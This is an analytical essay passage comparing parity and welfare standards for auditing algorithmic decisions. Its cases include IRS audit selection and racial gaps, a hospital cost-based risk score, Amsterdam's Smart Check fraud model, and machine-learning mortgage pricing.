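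Other methods use knowledge from outside the system. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) evaluates models that predict neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine whose recovery doctors observe. It scores a model in the usual way on patients whose outcome is certain and against experts' guesses for the rest. The guesses are imperfect, but leaving those patients out would bias the evaluation. The same paper describes an approach by Lakkaraju and co-authors that uses differences between human decision-makers. A lenient judge releases defendants whom a strict judge would have held, so an auditor can observe how such people behave.

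A welfare auditor has more missing data to deal with. Repayment is missing only for refused applicants, but for every applicant the auditor can observe only how they fared under the decision they received, not how they would have fared under the other one. Records may also lack race or sex, and estimating race from names and addresses introduces errors. A welfare score that weights people by how badly off they are avoids this problem because it needs no group labels. However, it requires data on how badly off they are, which an employer's files seldom contain.

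### Need, gain and the choice of outcome

A randomised experiment provides a comparison group, which deployed systems usually lack. In the Kenyan study that Haushofer and colleagues used, the charity GiveDirectly offered about $1,000 to every household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages. Eligible households in the other villages show how the recipients would have fared without the money. Surveyors visited in random order, between 9 and 31 months after payments were due to start, so the researchers could follow the effects over time.

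The study also suggests why the poorest households were not the ones whose consumption rose most. Household size was by far the best predictor of both need and gain, and the households that gained most had more working-age adults. They were also more likely to have received a loan in the previous year and to have been refused one, which suggests they had uses for money that they could not finance. Having an elderly member was the next best predictor of low consumption without the transfer. A retired widow living alone may need cash more than her neighbours do but have fewer ways to turn it into a higher income.

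To find out whether ranking households by need does less good than another ranking, an auditor has to estimate how much they gain. The obvious method exaggerates the gains, because the half of households with the largest estimates includes those whose estimates are too high by chance. To avoid this, Haushofer and colleagues split the sample into five parts, classified the households in each part with a model trained on the other four, repeated this 150 times with different splits, and then measured the actual gains of the selected groups. When they tried an ordinary linear regression, it selected households whose predicted gains were far larger than their actual gains. Sharma and Wilder observe that predicting need requires only data on how people fare without a programme, which agencies often already have. This helps explain why so many agencies predict need without estimating gains.

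The ranking also depends on which outcome the auditor chooses. When researchers in Kenya used a food security index, based on questions such as how often people skipped meals, the most deprived households seemed to gain more, and the conflict between need and gain disappeared. The conflict returned when they used the household's total food consumption. The index describes a typical person's diet, and a large family had to share the same $1,000 among more people. Both are reasonable measures of whether a household has enough to eat.

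Gains in consumption, assets and income tended to go to the same Kenyan households, but *Cash versus Kind* (2021), a trial in Rwanda, found no such pattern. It compared a child nutrition programme with cash and used a causal forest to find who would do better with each. Who would do better with each on one outcome had little to do with who would on another. Matching people to the kind of help that suits them was promising for a policymaker with a single narrow goal, but brought only modest gains on broad measures of welfare. An auditor who reported only the outcome with the best result could therefore make almost any targeting rule look well designed.

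### Effects on other people

The equation that combines Y¹ and Y⁰ into one person's outcome assumes that decisions about other people don't affect that outcome. Kasy adopts this assumption for simplicity, but it fails in many markets. For example, suppose 200 people are looking for work in a town with 100 vacancies. A training course for half of them raises their employment rate from 50% to 70%, and the rate for the other half falls to 30% because the number of jobs is fixed. Comparing the two halves suggests that the course raises employment by 40 points, but it has only changed who gets the 100 jobs.

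The Kenyan transfers also raised spending among neighbours who received nothing, and the local economy grew by about $2.50 for every dollar that GiveDirectly paid out. These spillovers don't change which households to choose if every recipient causes equal spillovers. Haushofer and colleagues found no sign that different kinds of households benefited differently from their neighbours' transfers, but testing whether different recipients also generate different spillovers would have needed an even larger experiment. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) uses machine learning to design transfers that reduce poverty as much as possible for a given budget, and it leaves out effects on the wider economy. If transfers do stimulate local business, the true cost could be lower than its method implies.

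### Auditing the programme around the rule

Most audits take the budget and the data as given and examine who gets selected. In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) ask whether a programme should spend its next dollar on better predictions or on helping more people. They simulated a cash-transfer programme using survey data on 4,694 Ethiopian households. A short survey that helps predict a household's poverty costs $13, and a transfer is worth $100. At the start, the programme has data on 20% of households and pays 5% of them.

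Measured by how many poor households it reached, the programme already divided its budget efficiently between surveys and transfers, and spending on both should grow together. Measured with the same curve as Atkinson's function at ε = 3, it would have done better with more surveys and fewer transfers, and a new programme should spend much of its early budget on data. With a high ε, it matters more to distinguish the very poor from the fairly poor, which requires data. The British and American governments have used values of only 1.0 to 1.4, so an official following their guidance might reach a different conclusion.

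The same framework applied to German records of unemployed people suggests that a simple rule based on someone's past dealings with the employment agency captures nearly all the useful information. But this audit measures need, because it counts how many people at risk of long-term unemployment the agency reaches, not whether the agency's support helps them find work.

Cheaper data can also be worth some loss of accuracy. In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) report that surveys estimating a household's poverty from its characteristics are the most accurate way to choose recipients, but that phone data is more cost-effective when the budget is small relative to the number of households to screen. They estimate that phone-based selection would maximise welfare for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes.

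More accurate predictions can widen the gap between groups, as they do in Kasy and Abebe's hiring example. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, show that this effect is stronger when help is scarce. In their model, risk is normally distributed within each group, and the groups' average risks differ by Δ. A score tracks risk with precision ρ, between 0 and 1, and the system selects everyone whose score is above a threshold t. When few people can get help, the ratio of the two groups' selection rates grows roughly in proportion to exp(tρΔ). The table uses the average risks from their simulation, 0.8 and 0.3, and two groups of equal size.

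| Selection rates of the two groups | Half of everyone selected | One in twenty selected |
|---|---|---|
| Imprecise score (ρ = 0.2) | 52% and 48% | 5.5% and 4.5% |
| Exact score (ρ = 1) | 60% and 40% | 7.4% and 2.6% |

When the score is exact and places are few, members of the first group are nearly three times as likely to be selected. Moon and colleagues found the same pattern in records from a child welfare agency in Toronto and in American breast cancer data. However, they produced it by adding noise to existing scores, not by comparing systems of different accuracy.

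A wider gap between groups is not always harmful. In the cancer data, the predicted risk of dying within five years averaged 42% for black patients and 33% for white patients, so a more precise ranking would send more of a scarce treatment to black patients. Moon and colleagues say that whether this is good depends on facts outside their model, such as whether the system hands out a benefit or a burden.

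## What do the two standards say about algorithmic tax audits?

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited about one in 190 of the 148 million individual tax returns for 2014. An audit is a burden even on people who owe nothing, because they have to find documents and many get no refund until it is over. In two papers in the same 2025 issue of the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, separate teams with access to IRS records judged these audits, one by parity and the other by welfare.

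### How the agency picks returns

The IRS keeps the details of how it selects returns for audit secret so that people cannot game the system, but the outline is public. Some audit programmes follow simple rules, some rely on examiners' judgement, and others rank returns by a predicted risk score. Roughly 40% of individual audits are of people who claim the earned income tax credit (EITC), a payment to low-paid workers that rises with the number of children they have. It was worth up to $6,143 in 2014, and even people who owe no income tax can receive it.

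About three quarters of the 2014 audits of EITC claimants came from a programme called the Dependent Database. It checks each return against records such as birth certificates and custody decisions, applies rules and risk scores, and flags returns without an examiner reviewing the choice. The programme does not use race as an input, and the IRS does not collect it. Being selected for an audit is a burden, as a high COMPAS score was for defendants. Merit here means having underreported tax, and the outcome is the audit's effect on a household's money and time.

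The agency also audits a small random sample of returns almost line by line. Its 71,878 random audits for 2010 to 2014 largely solve the problem of selective labels, because they measure underreported tax even among people a risk score would not have flagged.

### Estimating a racial gap without data on race

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimated the probability that each taxpayer is black from first name F, surname S and neighbourhood G. By Bayes' rule,

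$$P(\text{black} \mid F, S, G) \propto P(F \mid \text{black}) \, P(S \mid \text{black}) \, P(G \mid \text{black}) \, P(\text{black}).$$

This assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which is probably false. But when the team matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, where most people state their race, the probabilities were roughly right.

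They then used two methods, which err in opposite directions, to turn the probabilities into audit rates. Suppose 100 taxpayers live in Northside, 80 of them black, and 100 live in Southside, 20 of them black. The agency audits 11% of black taxpayers and 6% of others in Northside, and 10% and 5% in Southside. Overall, the true audit rates are 10.8% for black taxpayers and 5.2% for others, a gap of 5.6 points. An evaluator who knows only where taxpayers live sees 10 audits in Northside and 6 in Southside.

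- **Weighting** counts every Northside resident as 80% black and every Southside resident as 20% black. The estimated gap is 2.4 points, which is too small because it blurs the difference between neighbours of different races.
- **Regression** measures how fast the audit rate rises with the probability of being black. It rises 4 points as the probability goes from 0.2 to 0.8, or 6.7 points from 0 to 1. This is too large, because it attributes to race the extra audits that come from living in Northside.

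The true disparity lies between the two estimates if the agency audits black taxpayers more often than others with the same predicted probability of being black, and audits people with a higher predicted probability more often than others of the same race. The North Carolina data supported both conditions for EITC claimants and for taxpayers as a whole.

Weighting gives audit rates of 1.24% for black taxpayers and 0.43% for others. With the regression estimate as the upper limit, the IRS audited black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Nearly all of the gap comes from audits by letter, and the rates for in-person audits hardly differ. Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often, and the IRS audits claimants of any race over four times as often as other people, but this explains only about a fifth of the gap. About 70% of it arises among claimants, where the ratio is 2.9 to 4.4.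 (Other ways of splitting the gap put that share anywhere between 32% and 83%.)

A gap in audit rates violates demographic parity. Black claimants underreport more on average, which a defender of the IRS could use to justify the gap. But when Elzayn and colleagues compared claimants who had underreported by similar amounts, they found that the IRS had audited black claimants more often at every level of underreporting.

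### Overclaimed credits or unpaid tax?

To find the source of the gap, the team simulated other ways of selecting claimants. They trained models on the random audits, using largely the same information the IRS has, and picked the top 1.45% of claimants, matching the actual audit rate. They also simulated a selector with perfect knowledge. The shares of audits in the table follow from the audit rates and black taxpayers' share of EITC claims, which is about 21%.

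| Claimants selected by | Audit rate, black | Audit rate, others | Black share of audits | Underreported tax per audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | 43% | – |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | 41% | $5,952 |
| Predicted total unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | 7% | $10,164 |
| Overclaimed credits, known perfectly | 2.31% | 1.23% | 33% | $9,595 |
| Total unpaid tax, known perfectly | 0.74% | 1.63% | 11% | $22,578 |

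A model built to find overclaimed credits nearly reproduces the actual racial gap in audits, while one built to find all unpaid tax reverses it. The people who owe the most run businesses and hide so much income that they appear poor enough for the credit, and they are disproportionately not black. Overclaimed credits usually involve a child. Auditors found a wrongly claimed dependent on about 27% of black claimants' returns and 16% of others'. One likely reason is that the law often stops people from claiming an unmarried partner's child, even if they help to support the child, and black Americans are less likely to marry.

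The focus on claimants goes back to a 1997 deal between House Republicans and the Clinton administration, which preserved the credit's funding in return for tougher enforcement. But Congress does not require the IRS to put overclaimed credits ahead of other unpaid tax.

Even if the tax agency knew exactly how much each claimant had overclaimed, auditing those with the largest overclaims would mean auditing black claimants at nearly twice the rate of others. Like any perfect predictor, this method would satisfy equalized odds if "qualified" meant having one of the largest overclaims. This illustrates Kasy's objection that an agency can satisfy a parity metric while looking for the wrong thing, a mistake that evaluators have also found in health care. The choice of target explains only part of the gap. Prediction errors widen it, partly because birth certificates of children on black taxpayers'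 returns more often lack the father's details.

Changing the target would raise the share of audited claimants with substantial business income from 3% to 93%. Auditing one of them costs about $370 in examiner time, compared with $23 for other claimants, so the average audit would cost about $345 instead of $33. For the extra $312, it would uncover about $4,200 more in unpaid tax. But on a fixed budget, the agency could do only a tenth as many of these audits and would probably detect less unpaid tax in total.

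### How the model moves audits between rich and poor

Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) compared income groups instead of races in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*. In the random audits, richer people were more likely to have underreported, and the top tenth underreported the largest amounts. Yet in 2014 the IRS audited the lowest earners more often than any other group except people earning nearly $1 million.

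The team simulated about 1.1 million audits a year with different models. A classifier predicts whether someone has underreported by more than $200, and a regression model predicts by how much. Suppose one taxpayer has a 90% chance of owing $300 and another has a 30% chance of owing $20,000. The classifier ranks the first taxpayer higher, but the regression model ranks the second higher because the expected debts are $270 and $6,000, respectively.

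| Model | Revenue, $ billion a year | Audits of compliant people |
|---|---|---|
| Simple linear classifier, similar to the IRS's older method | 6.07 | 12.8% |
| Random forest classifier | 3.05 | 3.5% |
| The same, trained for demographic parity across incomes | 2.75 | 8.0% |
| The same, trained for equalized odds across incomes | 0.53 | 13.6% |
| The same, with audit rates that never fall as income rises | 3.00 | 4.0% |
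| Random forest regression | 10.22 | 23.3% |

The random forest was more flexible and more accurate than the linear classifier, but it raised half as much money and selected almost none of the richest fifth of taxpayers for audit. Regression shifted audits towards people with high incomes and raised more than three times as much as the random forest.

The parity constraints performed badly, but the test put them at a disadvantage. The team applied them while training the classifier on everyone, and the agency audits only the 0.644% with the highest scores, so the constraints did not even produce equal rates among the people selected. When the team left the predictions alone and constrained the choice of whom to audit, the cost was only $0.05 billion. This fits Rambachan and colleagues' result that a planner should pursue equity in the decision rule and accuracy in the model.

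When Black and colleagues gave the simulated agency a fixed budget in dollars and let it maximise the return on examiner time, it audited low-income people almost exclusively, even when it used regression. Audits by letter cost so little that they yield a higher return on this measure than audits of the rich.

### What the audits cost the people audited

*A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period and a fuller set of costs. Its estimates for in-person audits include the cost of managers, buildings and computers, because examiners' time on cases makes up only a fifth of the total cost. Each dollar spent auditing the poorer half of taxpayers brought in 96 cents, compared with $2.18 for taxpayers between the 90th and 99th income percentiles.

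About 27% of audit costs are fixed, so an extra audit costs less than the average one, which raises these returns to $1.31 and $2.99. The team also compared people the IRS had audited at random with similar unaudited people for up to 14 years. The extra tax the audited group paid in later years was worth 3.2 times what the audits themselves recovered. Including it multiplies the returns by 4.2, to about $5.50 per extra dollar spent on audits in the poorer half and $12.50 between the 90th and 99th percentiles. This deterrence effect accounts for roughly three quarters of both totals. The estimate of deterrence for the top 1% is too imprecise to use.

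Revenue is not welfare, since somebody pays it. To compare policies, Boning and colleagues use the marginal value of public funds (MVPF), which for an audit is the loss to taxpayers for every dollar the government gains after costs. If R is the revenue, B the burden on taxpayers in time, fees and hassle, and C the cost to the government, then

$$\text{MVPF} = \frac{R + B}{R - C}.$$

Suppose the IRS spends an extra $1,000 on audits of people between the 20th and 30th income percentiles. They pay $4,780 more in tax, now and later, and bear an estimated $500 burden, for a total loss of $5,280. The government keeps $3,780 after paying for the audits, so the marginal value of public funds (MVPF) is 5,280/3,780, or 1.40. The same $1,000 spent between the 90th and 99th percentiles raises $12,500. Those taxpayers lose $13,000 and the government keeps $11,500, which gives an MVPF of 1.13.

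Raising a net $1,000 therefore costs the poorer group $1,400 and the richer group $1,130. Moving audits from the poorer to the richer group improves welfare unless a dollar counts at least 1.23 times as much in the hands of the rich. Atkinson's function never gives the rich more weight when ε is zero or more, so even an evaluator who does not care about inequality should support the move. An evaluator might object to counting money that people already owed as a loss. If only the burden counts, the poorer group loses 13 cents per dollar raised and the richer group loses 4 cents, so the ranking stays the same.

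The burden estimate is the weakest number in the calculation. It comes from a survey average of $3,198 per in-person audit, and the researchers assume that the burden is proportional to the agency's costs. The deterrence figure may also be misleading at low incomes. Elzayn and colleagues cite evidence that audits can discourage people from claiming benefits they are entitled to, and the MVPF would count those unclaimed benefits as revenue.

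### Where the verdicts agree and where they part

Both standards support shifting audits from small credit claims to large amounts of unreported income. The shift would serve parity by ending the higher audit rate for black claimants, and welfare by raising money with less harm to the people who pay it. But the studies cover different audits, because Boning and colleagues left out audits by letter, which produce nearly all of the racial gap.

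For audits by letter, unlike in-person audits, the result of the welfare calculation could depend on the evaluator's inequality aversion (ε). If a letter audit recovers $5,950, costs the IRS $23 and burdens the claimant by $600 (an invented figure), its MVPF is 6,550/5,927, or about 1.11. That is slightly better than the MVPF of an in-person audit between the 90th and 99th percentiles, so an evaluator with ε = 0 would keep sending the letters. At ε = 1, a dollar lost by a claimant on $20,000 counts ten times as much as one lost by somebody on $200,000, and the letters look much worse.

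The two standards also differ on how far the IRS should shift towards choosing audits by predicted total unpaid tax. If it chose them all that way, it would audit non-black claimants at 3.8 times the rate of black claimants, which violates demographic parity in the other direction. If the averages in the simulation held, the IRS could equalise the rates by choosing about 42% of its audits by predicted credit overclaims and the rest by predicted total tax. Each audit would then detect about $1,800 less on average than if it chose them all by predicted total tax, and the agency would spend more of its effort on disputes about children in low-income families, so an evaluator who judges by welfare would see no reason to equalise the rates.

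Each study leaves out something that the other partly accounts for. The parity study's main results count an audit by letter the same as a long field audit. The welfare study groups people by income and ignores race, so its score would not change if the IRS audited black taxpayers three times as often as equally poor white taxpayers.

Neither study's headline figures separate wrongly audited people from the rest. Black and colleagues estimate that the regression model that raises the most revenue would audit about 262,000 compliant people a year, compared with 39,000 for the random forest classifier. The MVPF includes the burden on compliant people only in an average that also covers tax evaders. Some compliant people are never recorded as compliant, because the IRS generally disallows the credit when a claimant does not answer its letter, even if the claim was correct. Black taxpayers are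 less likely to respond.

### What the IRS has changed

IRS commissioner Werfel (2023) told Congress in September 2023 that the agency's own work had confirmed the general findings on race. He promised far fewer letter audits of credit claimants and said the IRS had changed how its risk scores treat information about where children live. The agency also planned to test two new audit selection models.

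The IRS division that handles most EITC audits started 183,607 of them in fiscal 2023 and 86,521 in fiscal 2024, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA). Halving the number of audits halves the racial gap in percentage points, but if the agency chooses returns in the same way, it still audits black claimants about three times as often as others. The choice of model therefore matters more for that ratio than the number of audits. The IRS introduced a new scoring model in 2024, and that August it began testing a machine-learning model that looks for false business expenses, a target closer to the one Elzayn and colleagues recommend.

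IRS officials told TIGTA that people with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of audit, regardless of who they are. This is close to equalized odds. But the IRS had set no goals for reducing the gap, and TIGTA could not see how it would measure noncompliance by race. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year. A few months earlier, the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) had called the changes promising but said the available data did not show whether they would work.

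Since then the IRS has lost many of the people it would need for harder audits. The Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections* reports that its examination and collection staff fell from 27,217 in late 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026. The IRS started 30% fewer audits of individuals in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2024, and 27% fewer of people with incomes above $400,000, so the cuts had not yet shifted audits towards the poor. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that audit revenue fell 35%, to $6.5 billion. Treasury officials point to a 12% rise in all enforcement revenue early in fiscal 2026, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*, though most of that money comes from unpaid balances, not audits.

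The advisory committee had blamed earlier budget cuts for part of the racial gap, because the agency lost more of the senior staff who handle complex returns than of the examiners who handle EITC claims. The fixed-budget simulations suggest that the same danger exists now.

The IRS hopes that software will make up for some of its lost staff. PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk* reports that the agency's uses of AI grew from 10 in August 2022 to 126 by a March 2026 count, and that machine-learning models now score millions of returns for the risk of noncompliance. In September 2026, a new report found hundreds of uses, some of which the agency had not yet assessed for risk (Cohn 2026, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*). In October, the head of the agency was promoting an "AI-first IRS" (Heckman 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's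 workforce*).

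## What have audits of health, benefit-fraud and credit systems found?

The kind of unpaid tax the IRS looks for largely determines whether it audits black or non-black claimants more often. Researchers had earlier found a similar problem in a score hospitals used to choose patients for extra care.

### A health score that predicted cost

Many American health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so the health systems rank patients with commercial risk scores. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. The study used 2013 to 2015 records of 43,539 white and 6,079 black primary care patients at a large academic hospital. The researchers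 knew the score's inputs and its target, which outsiders seldom do. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The manufacturer left race out of the score and trained it to predict a patient's medical costs over the coming year. The score looked fair as a predictor of cost. Black patients with a median score went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients averaged $35,541 and white patients $34,059. A given score meant roughly the same cost for either race. This is calibration within groups, which Hedden thinks fairness requires.

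Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Based on earlier clinical studies, the difference in diabetes severity alone implies a 30% difference in mortality.

Both findings can hold because black patients received less care than equally ill white patients. With the same number of chronic conditions, they cost $1,801 a year less. They had smaller bills for surgery and specialists, and larger ones for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the data had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, such as transport, childcare, distrust of doctors and doctors' own prejudice. Even a perfect forecast of costs would have ranked black patients too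 low for their health. Like Kasy's perfect predictor, the score passed a parity test by accurately predicting what the payer cared about.

Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those scoring above the 97th percentile, so about 4.5% of them qualified automatically, compared with 2.8% of white patients. An auditor who checked only for demographic parity, by comparing selection rates, would have wrongly concluded that the score favoured black patients.

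Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the black share of the top 3% under other rules.

| How the hospital fills the places | Black share |
|---|---|
| Original score | 17.7% |
| Original score, then swapping in sicker black patients | 46.5% |
| New model that predicts total cost | 14.1% |
| New model that predicts chronic conditions | 26.7% |

The study's best-known figure, 46.5%, overstates what a better score would achieve. To get it, the researchers replaced white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. That procedure uses illnesses that a score would have to predict, and it ignores white patients below the cut-off who are just as sick. The two new models are a better comparison because the researchers trained them in the same way, one to predict cost and the other to predict illness. The black share was nearly twice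 as high under the illness model.

Switching from the cost model to the illness model would have had a downside for the payer, because the patients ranked highest by the illness model account for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for those ranked highest by the cost model. White patients whose bills were high for their state of health would also have lost places. Doctors' discretion had corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been drawn at random from each band of scores.

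Obermeyer and colleagues used a parity metric, calibration, to expose the problem, measuring it against illness instead of cost. A welfare evaluator would also want to know how much the programme improves each patient's health. Health systems assume that the sickest patients gain most, but in the Kenyan cash experiment the neediest households did not. Obermeyer's team also ran checks to rule out a large programme effect on that year's health measures, which would have distorted their comparison. So it is unclear how much health the excluded black patients lost, although experts widely consider these programmes effective.

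The manufacturer confirmed the bias on a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a score that combined predicted cost with predicted illness, which cut the bias by 86% on one measure (84% according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*). A later study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, tested the choice of prediction target with a different metric, based on how readily a model learns from each group's data. The racial difference disappeared among high-risk patients when the target was chronic conditions instead of cost, but it remained among lower-risk patients whichever target the study used.

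### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud detector

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing a system to check welfare applications, shortly before the harm done by a similar national system became widely known. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Some families fell into poverty, and the government resigned in 2021.

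Amsterdam's system, Smart Check, gave each application a risk score and flagged those with high scores for investigation. For *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports, working with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, got the model from the city. Privacy law barred officials from sharing individual files, so the journalists sent their tests to the city, which ran them and returned the totals.

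The model used 15 features, such as assets and previous benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original version:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
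| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

As with COMPAS, the answer depends on whether mistaken flags are counted as a share of blameless applicants or of flagged applicants. Blameless non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be flagged than blameless Dutch applicants, but flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong.

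The city chose to equalise wrong flags as a share of each whole group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure made the gap look smaller. The share was 29% higher for non-Dutch applicants, but a blameless non-Dutch applicant was 70% more likely to be flagged than a blameless Dutch one. The gaps differ because about 60% of non-Dutch applicants were recorded as worth investigating, against 47% of Dutch applicants, so a smaller share of the non-Dutch group was blameless. If the city had cut the non-Dutch share of wrong flags to 13.7%, equal to the Dutch share, a blameless non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a blameless Dutch one.

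The records are weak evidence. Officials had marked more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, but in ordinary practice they flagged only about 7% of benefit recipients. The city admitted that the marks were open to interpretation. If officials had been quicker to see fault in migrants' files, the table would not show it.

The city next ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, without affecting the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. Human caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch citizens more often.

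To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted its training data so that equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants counted as deserving investigation. Suppose 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the data deserved it. Counting each of those Western cases 1.25 times and each of those non-Western cases 0.83 times brings both to about 50. Counting the other Western cases 0.83 times and the other non-Western cases 1.25 times keeps each group's total at about 100. A model trained on the reweighted data is less likely to treat traits correlated with nationality as signs that someone should be investigated.

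The reweighting almost closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the city's measure. It also widened the gap in how often a flag was mistaken, as expected when base rates differ. Full-time parents already faced more wrong flags than other applicants, and the reweighting widened that gap too, which the city had not checked for.

### The live pilot

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review story, reports that in 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than others, and by Lighthouse Reports' count it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. It was meant to reduce investigations and find more errors in each batch, but it increased investigations and was no better than caseworkers at picking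 the right cases.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low, which the city could easily have raised. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and chance may have played a part. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% difference would then mean that 98 women and 80 men were wrongly flagged, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the same relative difference.

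Project staff wanted another 12 months of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a system with so much bias. The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. It went back to its caseworkers, who, according to the city's own tests, also wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often.

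Amsterdam could run these tests because it knew its applicants' nationality, but many agencies lack such data. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) uses a method that searches for groups a system treats unusually, without needing to know anyone's ethnicity or sex. It examines the simple set of rules that the Dutch agency for education used from 2012 to 2023 to decide which students to check. Those rules contributed to indirect discrimination.

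### What a count of welfare effects would have added

Amsterdam consulted a council of benefit recipients and their advocates. "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, told the journalists. None of the measures in the table shows whether a recipient is better or worse off.

An evaluator judging by welfare would start with how a flag affects the applicant. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the public entry on Smart Check, one official checks whether the application merits investigation, another investigates, and a third decides on the benefit. An applicant whom the first official clears may hardly notice. One who is fully investigated may have to hand over bank statements, let officials into their home, and wait for money they need for rent. The city's measure counts each case as one wrong flag.

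The evaluator would also count how many people are wrongly investigated. Suppose caseworkers would have flagged 7% of the 1,600 applications, half of them wrongly, and a model flags 20%, also half of them wrongly. The number of people wrongly investigated rises from 56 to 160. If those 160 are spread evenly across groups, the model passes the city's test. The model also finds 104 more errors, so the evaluator's verdict depends on how much finding an error is worth.

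The city had projected that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. Under the British Treasury's weights, a euro withheld from a poor household counts for more than a euro saved for a median-income household. Stopping an overpayment therefore lowers the welfare score, unless the evaluator excludes money that people were not entitled to. But if the city would later have discovered the overpayment and demanded it back, stopping it early spares the applicant a debt and can raise the score.

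A welfare comparison could include options other than catching fraud. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people entitled to assistance who do not apply. A city councillor wondered whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person. A parity audit can compare Smart Check with caseworkers, but it does not test whether outreach would have been a better use of €535,000.

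Parity did matter to the decision, though. Without the bias tests, the city might have adjusted the threshold and kept using the system, and it would not have learned that its caseworkers were biased too.

### Who gains when lenders predict better

In *Predictably Unequal*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) compared traditional and machine-learning models for predicting defaults on American mortgages, and found that black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from the machine-learning models. In their model of the credit market, machine learning makes interest rates more unequal both between groups and within them.

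They distinguish two ways this could happen. A flexible model may work out a borrower's race from other features, which they call triangulation. It may also capture relationships that a simpler model misses, such as a debt that predicts default only at low incomes. They attribute the changes mainly to the second cause, flexibility, so removing traces of race from the data would not undo most of the effect.

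An invented example shows why a more accurate credit model helps some borrowers and hurts others. Group 0 has 80 safe borrowers and 20 risky ones, and Group 1 has 40 safe and 60 risky. An old model cannot distinguish safe borrowers from risky ones, so everyone pays the same interest rate. A new model can, so the rate rises for risky borrowers and falls for safe ones, who make up 80% of Group 0 and 40% of Group 1.

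If the lender cannot vary the rate, it can only approve or refuse, using the earlier threshold of an 86% chance of repayment. Safe borrowers repay 95% of the time.

| Risky borrowers repay | Old prediction for everyone | Loans under the old model | Loans under the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 89% | 100 in each group | 80 in Group 0, 40 in Group 1 |
| 70% of the time | 85% | None | 80 in Group 0, 40 in Group 1 |

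The gap in approval rates grows from zero to 40 points in both rows, so both changes are equally bad under demographic parity. But 80 people lose their loans in the upper row, while 120 people in the lower row get loans they could not have had before. If the loans benefit borrowers, the welfare score falls in the upper row and rises in the lower row.

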